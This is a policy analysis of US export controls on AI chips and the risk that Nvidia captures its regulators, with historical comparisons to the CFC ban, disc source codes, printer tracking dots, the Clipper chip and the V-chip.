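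The act would change little immediately, because the administration has already declined to let Nvidia sell a Blackwell chip designed for China. Its purpose is to stop a president from reversing that decision in a trade deal. H200 sales could continue case by case. If the act took effect at the end of December 2026, the ban would last until at least the end of June 2028. Congress would then have to decide whether to extend it shortly before Huawei plans to ship the Ascend 970, in late 2028. That chip would be Huawei's first with a peak speed close to that of Nvidia's B200, though China probably wouldn't have it in large numbers.

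### Chips that foreign buyers distrust

A governance feature could also drive customers to Huawei. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The agency published no evidence that the H20 had such a function, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. If the Commerce Department used that act to require location checks, Nvidia could no longer say that its exported chips had no tracking function.

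China was already trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, so it may have used the issue as a pretext. Neutral countries matter more here. A government in Indonesia or Brazil might have nothing to do with smuggling and still dislike the US government being able to locate its computers, or perhaps turn them off. If Huawei offered a chip that didn't allow this, some buyers would accept lower performance, though others might distrust Huawei just as much.

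If neutral countries rejected American AI chips today, they would mostly have to do without, because Huawei couldn't supply many replacements. If those countries bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. That is about twice as much as all Chinese designers will make that year, and Chinese companies want the Chinese chips too. McGuire calculates that a single planned American sale of 35,000 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

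The United States and its allies have a few years before Huawei has chips to spare, and they can use that time to introduce features that foreign buyers might tolerate. A location check is easier to accept than a remote off-switch, particularly if outsiders can inspect the design and the chip reports to an international body instead of the Commerce Department. A feature that buyers hate would be harder to keep once they could buy from Huawei.

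### China's own chokepoints

China can also withhold materials that American and allied chipmakers need. Akimitsu's country scores imply that China processes between 81 and 90 percent of the world's rare earths and produces at least 98 percent of its gallium. Chipmakers use gallium in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between machines, and chipmaking equipment uses rare-earth magnets in its precise motors. An interruption in either supply could stop production.

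China uses export licenses much as the United States does. It began requiring them for gallium in August 2023, banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, and required licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced a rule similar to the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese license to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value, and officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and in November China suspended that rule and the gallium ban.

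This leverage probably helped end the 2025 restriction on chip design software, which covered three vendors and lasted 40 days. The restriction held only while the United States was willing to go without the minerals. A rule on Nvidia or ASML could end the same way, however few firms it covered.

China's leverage over minerals should be easier to escape than ASML's monopoly. Akimitsu finds that supply is concentrated because of where minerals are refined rather than where they are found. Gallium, for instance, occurs in trace amounts in aluminum ores, which many countries mine. Each time China restricts exports, it gives other countries a reason to build refineries, just as American chip controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to try Huawei. New refineries take years to build, but a gallium stockpile could be ready much sooner. American manufacturers use only about 20 tonnes a year, so the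 US government could store several years' supply in one warehouse before it tightened another control.

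## Does regulating only a few firms invite capture?

Foreign suppliers can weaken a chip control, but so can the firms it regulates if they persuade the government to write or enforce it in their favor. Economists have long argued that industries with a few large firms are especially good at this.

### Why small groups organize

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) starts from the fact that a weaker rule benefits every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it. Each firm would therefore like the others to pay for the lobbying. When there are only a few firms, though, one may gain so much that it would pay for all the lobbying itself.

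Suppose a rule costs an industry $3 billion, shared in proportion to sales. A firm with 80 percent of the market would pay $2.4 billion, while in a market of 60 equal firms, each would pay $50 million. If a $20 million lobbying campaign has a 10 percent chance of defeating the rule, the dominant firm can expect to save $240 million, so it pays for the campaign. Each of the 60 firms can expect to save only $5 million, so none would fund the campaign alone. They could split the bill at about $330,000 each, but any one of them would do better by letting the other 59 pay.

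Large groups can get around this with a trade association, and the American chip industry already has one whose members account for nearly all its revenue. A dominant firm still has an advantage within an association because it has the most reason to shape what the association asks for.

George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes, which firms can't legally do themselves. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads competed with trucks less. But the theory doesn't easily explain why Congress deregulated airlines and trucking around 1980 against the wishes of many of the companies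 it had protected.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people allege capture too easily. By its standard, proving capture requires an account of the public interest that others can challenge, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to plausibly cause it. The pattern must also be consistent or repeated, because a regulator that makes one decision a company likes may just agree with the company.

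### The case for having only a few firms

Concentration also makes firms easier to supervise. An agency with 30 auditors could assign all of them to one company, but in an industry of 60 companies, each auditor would have to cover two. A large company also has assets to pay fines and a reputation to protect, while a shell company can close when investigators arrive.

Large companies attract more outside scrutiny too. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Chairman Tim Scott told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he would demand that the company preserve all relevant records (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A neocloud with 1,000 GPUs would probably not get a Senate hearing. But the scrutiny of Nvidia came late, three years after it certified Megaspeed. A dominant firm may also be too important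 to punish severely, as TSMC is.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on its own federal lobbying in 2025 (Pritchard 2026, *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*). If all of that had gone to fighting the $2.4 billion cost in the example, a one in 480 chance of success would have justified the spending. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* puts spending on the effort to preserve sales to China at nearly $10.5 million, but Pritchard couldn't trace $3.7 million of that in the public filings.

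Access to officials may matter more than the money spent. CBS News reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. Its sources said he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The industry has tried to change the annual defense bill two years in a row. In September 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to restricted countries. Congress left the act out of the final defense bill.

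Summarizing a Politico report in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) writes that the two companies asked the White House and senior Commerce officials in September 2026 to get chip provisions in the fiscal 2027 bill removed or softened. Their targets included the AI Overwatch Act and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the lobbying could shape export policy to serve corporate revenue. The lobbying seems to have failed so far, since Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include three chip bills, although negotiators could still soften the text.

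Nvidia also has well-funded opponents. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which has publicly supported strict chip controls, outspent Nvidia on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

That comparison depends on how one counts. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* implies that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $6.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Stan puts the two AI developers' combined spending at $3.17 million, which would mean Nvidia spent nearly as much as both combined. By the watchdog's figures, the three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The watchdog notes that some AI companies favor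 more oversight, so a rise in lobbying doesn't by itself mean more pressure for weaker rules.

### Who knows whether chip tracking works?

Nvidia also knows more about its chips than the officials who would regulate them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the act's location-tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the act and once designed chips as a physicist, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

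Foster has an interest in passing the bill and says Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. But independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had announced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, three months before the association's statement.

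Both statements could still be honest. The association represents many designers, and some may lack Nvidia's security hardware. Locating a willing customer's chip is also much easier than locating one whose owner is trying to hide it, and a data center may have no internet connection. But the association objected to mandatory on-chip mechanisms, while the version of the bill that a House committee passed that month would also accept audits.

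An industry can influence regulation this way without lying to anyone. Congress couldn't test the chips itself, so an association's vague public doubt carried some weight, and Nvidia didn't have to correct it. CBS News' report about Teter makes the gap between the public and private accounts more troubling, although it doesn't show that Teter helped write the statement.

Companies that disagree with the association can help lawmakers here. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the act, arguing that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales. By December, Huang told senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he now warned that some customers and countries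 might not accept it, which is a different objection from saying it can't be built.

### The government's share of the sales

The government asked for a share of H20 revenue, and it still has a financial interest in the sales it licenses. Mills reports that since January 2026, H200 sales to China have been subject to a 25 percent tariff, volume limits and third-party testing. The government collects the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

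At an assumed price of $25,000 each, a million H200s would bring the government $6.25 billion, more than a hundred times BIS's annual enforcement budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials don't gain directly by approving licenses. It would also be only about a tenth of a percent of federal revenue, which makes it a weak budgetary motive. But it may matter more than its size suggests to a president who wants to announce a profitable deal with China.

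Nvidia also contributed $25 million to President Trump's White House ballroom, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026). Trump's accounts held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August 2026, according to another Post finding cited in *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security ‘Assurance' It Needed* (Shalev, 2026). A regulator will find it harder to convince people that its decisions are impartial when the president owns stock in the company it regulates, though neither the contribution nor the stock shows that money bought a decision.

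### The president and Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the government influenced who ran Nvidia, a company it was supposed to regulate. Huang resigned on November 12 amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. On November 17, Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company didn't intend to bring him back. Trump publicly urged the company to reinstate him over the next several days, and on November 23 the board voted unanimously to do so.

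NVIDIA's board said in its statement that directors had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident on that basis that Huang's return posed no national security risk. ABC News' *'I made the deal'* (2026) quotes Trump describing a larger role: "I convinced them. I made the deal." According to a Semafor report cited in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, the president phoned in to a board meeting to argue for Huang. Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to the board.

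Federal investigations of Nvidia's business were still under way. An official who found that the company had broken export rules would now have to contradict President Trump, who had publicly vouched for its chief executive. That pressure exists even if Nvidia did nothing wrong. Trump did say that the company should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

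Nvidia says it has complied with the law, and Huang testified that he believed the company hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang. Nvidia has formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes are useful, but they still rely on the company to check itself.

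The episode raises the opposite danger from capture, that a government may gain too much control over a single firm. Investors added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value on the day Huang returned. A president who can help bring about such a gain, and whose officials decide which foreign sales to license, can ask the firm for favors that no law requires. The president might ask for chips for a friendly government, or location data on a foreign company's computers. If Nvidia's tracking tool covers most of the world's AI chips, such a request could affect customers in dozens of countries.

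Foreign buyers already had reason to distrust tracking features, and DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would look like growing US government control over American AI technology. Clear legal limits on who may see location data would address that concern better than an assurance from Nvidia, because the November episode shows that the president can influence the company without regulation.

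### Does the record prove capture?

Nvidia has tried hard to influence chip policy, so the evidence of intent is good. Its success has been mixed.

| Decision | Did Nvidia benefit? | Known industry pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Congress leaves out the GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Yes | The industry association opposed the act |
| BIS eases H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Yes | Huang lobbied the president |
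| BIS restricts chips for overseas data centers serving Chinese companies, November 2026 | No | Nvidia's role is unclear |
| Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the defense bill, December 2026 | No | Nvidia and AMD lobbied to remove or soften chip provisions |

The H200 decision comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Policy moved towards Nvidia's interest, and Occhino cites a report that Huang's efforts to persuade Trump frustrated national security officials. But Trump was also negotiating with China over trade and may have wanted to allow the sales anyway. People also disagree about whether the sales harmed the public interest. Warren sees them as a favor to Nvidia, but someone who thinks they keep China dependent on American technology would consider them good policy.

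The record as a whole doesn't meet the test, because the government hasn't consistently sided with the company. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on the same day Nvidia reinstated Huang. More evidence may come soon, since the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

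In the leadership episode, the government was influencing the company, so it doesn't count as capture under this definition. But the episode could make later decisions easier to capture, because both the president and the company now have a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass them.

### Do the rules keep out small firms?

Stigler would expect large companies to welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which matters much more to a small company. If adding and certifying a security block cost $10 million, Nvidia would spend about 0.01% of its AI revenue for nine months of 2025, while a start-up with $50 million in sales would spend a fifth of its revenue.

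Some existing rules do favor established companies, such as the foundry rule's list of approved designers and the November exemption for American-owned companies in Southeast Asia. BIS had security reasons for both provisions, and there is little evidence that Nvidia or the hyperscalers asked for them as protection from competition.

Nvidia's lobbying also fits Stigler's theory poorly, because the company has mostly fought new restrictions. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens regulation instead of using it to keep competitors out. Relaxing the rules would help if they mainly protected Nvidia from competitors, but it would reward the company's lobbying if the main problem was that the rules were too weak.

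A regulator can help small firms without exempting them completely. It could publish a free security design, pay for the first round of testing, and promise a decision on each new designer within, say, 90 days. It could also exempt prototypes, as the industry association asked. A large exemption would be riskier, because a front company could split its order to stay under the limit.

### Making capture harder

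Independent testing would help most with disputes like the one between Foster and the industry association. A public laboratory could buy chips on the open market, try to fake their location and publish how often it succeeded. At $400,000 a year each, a dozen engineers would cost $4.8 million, or about 9 percent of BIS's enforcement budget. Industry groups have asked for a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before Congress requires any tracking. That is reasonable if the review has a deadline, but without one it would be an easy way to delay the rule for years.

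Open standards let outsiders inspect a security block instead of relying on the designer's description, but companies can still control the standard, as the four founders of Caliptra do. A regulator that adopted such a standard should have its own vote and the right to keep using an older version if the companies weakened the rule by changing the design.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose a way to watch the regulator. Regulators and firms often get better results by cooperating, but cooperation also makes capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public-interest group access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to sue or prosecute. A regulator that ignored a violation would then know that someone else could act on it. They would also let other groups compete for the role, in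 case the firm captures the first one.

Their plan is harder to use for chips, because the files contain trade secrets and sometimes intelligence. A small panel with security clearances could read the files and publish a summary, though it would still depend on the government for its clearances. Letting Congress, including the minority party, appoint some of the members would make it harder for one administration to remove every critic.

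A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. This can remove a rule that has outlived its purpose, but it also lets a company escape the rule on a known date if it can keep Congress from acting. The AI Overwatch Act's temporary ban has this weakness. Putting the expiry date on exemptions would often be better. If permission to sell H200s to China lapsed every year, Nvidia would have to make a public case for renewing it, and inaction would favor its critics.

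A regulator could also give related duties to companies in two layers of the supply chain, so that companies in both layers would have to cooperate to weaken the control. For example, chip designers could report where their chips are, while cloud operators report which chips they have. This works best when the companies have opposed interests. Google competes with Nvidia in chip design and would gain if Nvidia lost sales for breaking the rules, so it has a reason to report discrepancies. TSMC has much less reason, because it earns more when Nvidia sells more chips.

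Nvidia's investments could weaken such checks further. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). A cloud operator that Nvidia partly owns, or that needs its money to expand, may not want to report missing chips. The regulator should therefore require companies to disclose these stakes, and shouldn't treat reports from two companies as independent when one has a large investment in the other.

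## What happened when other technologies were regulated through their manufacturers?

Governments and industry bodies have tried before to control how people use a product by regulating its manufacturers. Some of those attempts are decades old, so we can see how people got around them and what the companies gained. The five cases here range from a worldwide treaty on chemicals to an encryption chip that hardly anyone bought.

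### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity at the time, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major producers. A regulator would have had to cover somewhat more companies than that, since thirteen producers founded the industry's joint programs for testing substitutes (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). Papers from a United Nations Environment Programme workshop (UNEP, 1986) note that enforcement costs less when there are fewer companies to regulate.

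The Montreal Protocol of 1987 left each government to regulate its own producers and importers. As signed, it froze CFC output at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and then cut it in steps to half. Governments later agreed to a ban, which took effect in 1996 in industrialized countries and in 2010 in developing ones, with small exceptions. TEAP's *Task Force Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2019), by the treaty's technical advisers, puts 24 industrialized countries' share of 1986 production at 90 percent, though its tonnages (908,000 out of 1.07 million) come to 85 percent. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

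DuPont fought regulation of CFCs for a decade. It had promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it lobbied for delay, and in 1980 it helped organize an industry alliance against further limits. In September 1986 it supported an international cap. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

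A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the commercial decision came earlier, in 1986. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, and buyers would hardly notice the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But no one would switch while CFCs were still for sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It had also spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner. The science and the threat of stricter American rules mattered too, and it is hard to say which of these was decisive.

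The large producers gained from the treaty, though less than they had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water instead of buying a new chemical. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited some of the substitutes DuPont was counting on. Small producers, especially in developing countries, mostly lost their business.

### Smuggled and unreported CFCs

CFC smuggling began almost as soon as production became illegal. Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* reports that CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in Mexico or India, where making them was still legal, and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*, a misdated press release from January 1995, describes the first known American indictment for CFC smuggling, which involved 100 tons. At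 the newspaper's prices, that load would have sold for at least $2.2 million more than it cost. A Florida prosecutor called CFCs second only to cocaine in value among the contraband coming through Miami, according to the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* puts the illegal trade in the mid-1990s at 20,000 tonnes a year. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the European industry body EFCTC, puts it at up to 38,000 tons, or a fifth of the legal trade. Much of the illegal supply came from Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports at least seven Russian plants still running, with a combined capacity of 52,700 tonnes. The treaty had no licensing system for imports and exports until 1997.

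Those estimates equal about 2 to 4 percent of the world's 1986 production, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled AI chips. At that level, the CFC trade was only a minor problem because the ozone layer responds to the world total, whereas the smuggled chips are concentrated in the country the controls target.

A more serious breach came after the worldwide ban. From about 2013, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell more slowly than expected. Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent or more of the extra emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. TEAP estimated that explaining the global rise in emissions would require 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of unreported production a year, most of it probably for insulating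 foam. Emissions then dropped sharply. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, finds that eastern China's emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019, although nobody has identified the source of the remaining extra emissions.

None of the official production reports had shown the hidden CFC-11 production. Scientists found it because CFC-11 leaks into air that anyone can sample. AI chips leave no such trace, but TEAP's other method is easier to copy. TEAP worked out how much carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient, the hidden plants would have needed and which countries had enough to spare. A regulator could similarly work out how much high-bandwidth memory hidden accelerator production would need and which countries had enough to spare.

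The largest difference is the role of substitutes. The treaty succeeded because users moved to other chemicals, which DuPont could sell them. But a Chinese company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei escapes the export control, and Nvidia loses the sale. Nvidia also has no aging, low-margin product it would be glad to see banned.

### Codes on optical discs

A factory makes a CD by cutting a master with a laser and then molding thousands of copies from it. In 1994 IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, and Philips, which had developed the CD with Sony, introduced source identification codes. The mastering machine writes one code into the disc, and the mold stamps another near the center hole. An investigator who bought a pirate disc could use the codes to find out which plant had made it.

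The system began as a voluntary scheme and had to reach hundreds of pressing plants. Record companies could require the codes when they placed orders, which was enough to bring in plants that wanted legal work. To reach the others, governments passed laws requiring plants to have a license and use a code, often after American pressure. Hong Kong did so in 1998, Malaysia in 2000 and Taiwan in 2001. Most legitimate plants probably used the codes, but there is no reliable figure for the share of all discs that carried them, because pirate producers didn't report their output.

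Pirates could grind the code off a mold or buy one that never had it. In response, IFPI set up a forensic laboratory that matched discs to plants by the tiny marks each machine leaves. Pirates had more success moving production elsewhere. After China closed 15 plants in 1996, while the United States was threatening tariffs on about $2 billion of its goods, production grew in Hong Kong and Macau. As those places tightened their rules, production spread to other parts of Asia. A crackdown in Bulgaria in the late 1990s pushed equipment into Ukraine, and in 2002 the United States put tariffs on $75 million of Ukrainian goods because the country still had no adequate law for its disc plants.

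Honest plants paid little for the codes and got some protection from lawsuits, since they could show which discs were not theirs. The record companies got less than they wanted. IFPI estimated that people bought 1.2 billion pirate CDs in 2005, more than a third of all CDs sold. By then many pirates were burning discs on ordinary computers and didn't need a plant, and many listeners had stopped buying discs because they could copy music over the internet.

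A disc production line fits in a large room, and its owner can ship it to another country in a few weeks. TSMC could not avoid a similar rule by moving, because an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on ASML's engineers. The comparison fits cloud operators much better, since a company that rents out a few thousand GPUs can move them from Malaysia to a country with weaker rules almost as easily as a pirate could move a disc line.

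### Tracking dots and banknote detection

By the mid-1980s, color copiers were becoming good enough to copy money. Xerox and Canon developed a way for their machines to cover each page with yellow dots that are nearly invisible in ordinary light. The pattern encodes the machine's serial number and, on many models, the date and time. If the police found a counterfeit note, the manufacturer could help them identify the machine and perhaps its buyer.

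Other makers adopted similar codes. A second measure prevents banknotes from being copied. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that copiers recognize, and a group of central banks supplies separate detection software to companies that make printers, scanners and image editors. Adobe added this software to Photoshop in 2003.

Perhaps one or two dozen companies make color laser printers and copiers, and they did all this largely without public legislation. The public learned of the tracking dots only in 2004, through a Dutch investigation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded one of the patterns the following year. It kept a list of affected models but eventually stopped and advised readers to assume that every recent color laser printer had some form of tracking.

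Anyone who knows about the tracking dots can easily get around them. Black-and-white printers don't make them, and researchers in Dresden released free software in 2018 that hides the real pattern among extra dots. Counterfeiters also had cheap inkjet printers. The US Treasury said that digital equipment produced under 1 percent of the counterfeit notes found in the United States in 1995 and nearly 40 percent in 2002. Many of those notes were poor copies. Near-universal adoption of the controls didn't stop people from printing money at home, though there might have been far more counterfeits without them.

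The yellow toner for the tracking code cost copier makers almost nothing, and the code calmed fears that could have led governments to restrict color copiers. The makers later lost trust, because a code meant to trace counterfeiters can also identify someone who leaks a document or prints a political leaflet.

The printer dots worked largely because few people knew about them, and a chip designer can't rely on that secrecy. Someone who buys an office printer has no reason to study its output under blue light, but a smuggler with $100 million of accelerators would want to find any tracking function. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about tracking functions. The dots also stay on the paper wherever it goes, whereas a trained AI model carries no record of the chips that trained it.

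### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls well enough to defeat a wiretap. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls strongly but sent a locked copy of each call's key along with the call. Two government agencies would each hold half of what was needed to unlock it. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

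The government had to deal with only two companies because only Mykotronx made the Clipper chip, under license, and only AT&T made a full product with it. No law required anyone to use Clipper, but export rules, which treated encryption as a weapon, pressured companies to adopt it. A company could freely sell strong encryption without a government key at home but would not get a license to sell it abroad. It could export Clipper products anywhere.

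In 1994, Blaze, of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the chip's check on the locked key was too weak. A modified device could use the encryption while sending a key that was useless to the police. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective and stressed that it was available to companies "on a strictly voluntary basis".

The flaw made the front page of the *New York Times*, but Blaze himself doesn't think it caused the project to fail. Criminals had no reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. The store of keys would have been a target for foreign spies. Clipper required a special chip, while ordinary computers could increasingly encrypt in software at almost no cost. Foreign companies also sold alternatives, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the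 United States. The government relaxed the export rules around the end of the decade and gave up on holding the keys.

AT&T got the government's order but lost the product it had planned to sell. Encryption seems to have hindered the police less than they feared. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, which lists 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them and still got the evidence in all six, though the report can't include wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected them to fail.

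Nvidia now uses the Clipper chip as an argument against controls in AI chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors" and warns that a kill switch would be a single point of failure. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply, in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill rules out any requirement for backdoors or kill switches. Their argument is stronger here, because a location check doesn't let anyone read a customer's data. Nvidia has a much better case against a remote off-switch, but it already holds the keys that sign its firmware, and a thief who stole them could do a lot of damage without any government mandate.

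Clipper was also cheaper to replace than AI chips are. People could use a free encryption program on hardware they already owned. Software can't make a laptop perform like a cluster of 50,000 GPUs, so a buyer who dislikes a governance feature has to find another chip.

### The V-chip

The V-chip is a circuit that lets parents block television programs by their rating. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required every new set sold in the United States to include one if its screen was 13 inches or larger. The Federal Communications Commission gave manufacturers until July 1999 to put it in half of their models and until January 2000 to put it in all of them. The rule applied to dozens of companies, most of them foreign. They complied almost completely, because the circuit added at most a few dollars to the price of a set and a company that left it out would have lost the American market.

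Broadcasters sent a rating with each program, and the V-chip in the television blocked anything rated above the level a parent had chosen. But a parent first had to find the menu and choose a level. In surveys of parents by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, only 7 percent were using the V-chip in 2001, while 15 percent in 2004 and 16 percent in 2007 said they had used it.

The foundation's 2004 survey shows where the other 85 percent went.

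| Parents in 2004 | Share |
|---|---|
| Had used the V-chip | 15% |
| Knew they had one but hadn't used it | 20% |
| Had bought a new set but didn't think it had one | 39% |
| Hadn't bought a new set since January 2000 | 26% |

More than four years after the V-chip deadline, a quarter of parents still didn't own a television the rule covered, and a larger share, 39 percent, had one without realizing it. A child could avoid the V-chip by watching an old set in another room, or by watching news and sports, which had no ratings, but almost nobody needed to. Manufacturers neither gained nor lost much, since they all bore the same small cost.

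Parents could ignore the V-chip because Congress made its use optional. A location check on an AI chip would be compulsory, so it wouldn't depend on owners' interest. It could still fail if the government lacked interest, since the location reports would be useless if BIS had no one to act on them.

### What explains the differences?

| Case | Companies bound | Legal means | Coverage | Main way around it |
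|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | About 13 main producers | Treaty and national limits | 85% of 1986 output, later every country | Smuggling and unreported plants |
| Optical discs | Hundreds of plants | Industry code, then licensing laws | Most legal plants | Moving abroad, then home copying |
| Copiers and printers | One or two dozen makers | Mostly private agreement | Nearly all color laser machines | Machines without dots |
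| Clipper chip | 2 | Export rules and government orders | Almost none of the market | Other encryption |
| V-chip | Dozens of makers | Act of Congress | All new sets of 13 inches or more | Little need, since few parents used it |

Having few producers doesn't explain the results well. Clipper had the fewest and failed completely, while the V-chip reached practically every new television through dozens of companies. The Clipper count was misleading because it covered only the makers of one approved product and left out everyone else who could supply good encryption, including any competent programmer. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI chips by counting only Nvidia and leaving out Google or Huawei.

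Controls have done better when they were cheap. Manufacturers widely adopted the dots, the disc codes and the V-chip, all of which cost little. CFC substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs but added little to the price of a refrigerator, so cost seems to matter relative to the price of the finished product. Clipper, by contrast, made a cheap product expensive. By this standard, a location check on a $37,000 accelerator should be easy to introduce, unless it slows the chip down or drives away customers, which could cost far more than the circuit.

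Whether substitutes helped or hurt a regulation depended on whether the regulator was content for people to use them. Substitutes made the CFC ban affordable, but they ruined the Clipper chip, and home copying did much the same to the disc codes. Washington does not want people to use Huawei's chips as substitutes, and only the scarcity of those chips keeps them from doing more damage to the controls.

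Agreement between manufacturers and regulators seems to have been important for CFCs and printers, where companies worked hard to make the rules succeed. But AT&T also cooperated on Clipper, and its customers still had no reason to buy the result. Television makers would have installed the V-chip even if they had opposed it. Agreement seems to matter most when the regulator can't easily check the manufacturer's work. Chip firmware is hard to check, so Nvidia's cooperation would be worth having, even if the regulator had to offer faster export approvals in return.

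The cases also suggest that the outcome depends partly on how much a rule requires of users, which has little to do with the manufacturers. Printer owners didn't have to do anything for the dots to appear on their pages. Parents had to learn a menu, and most didn't. Clipper customers had to pay extra for something that could be used against them.

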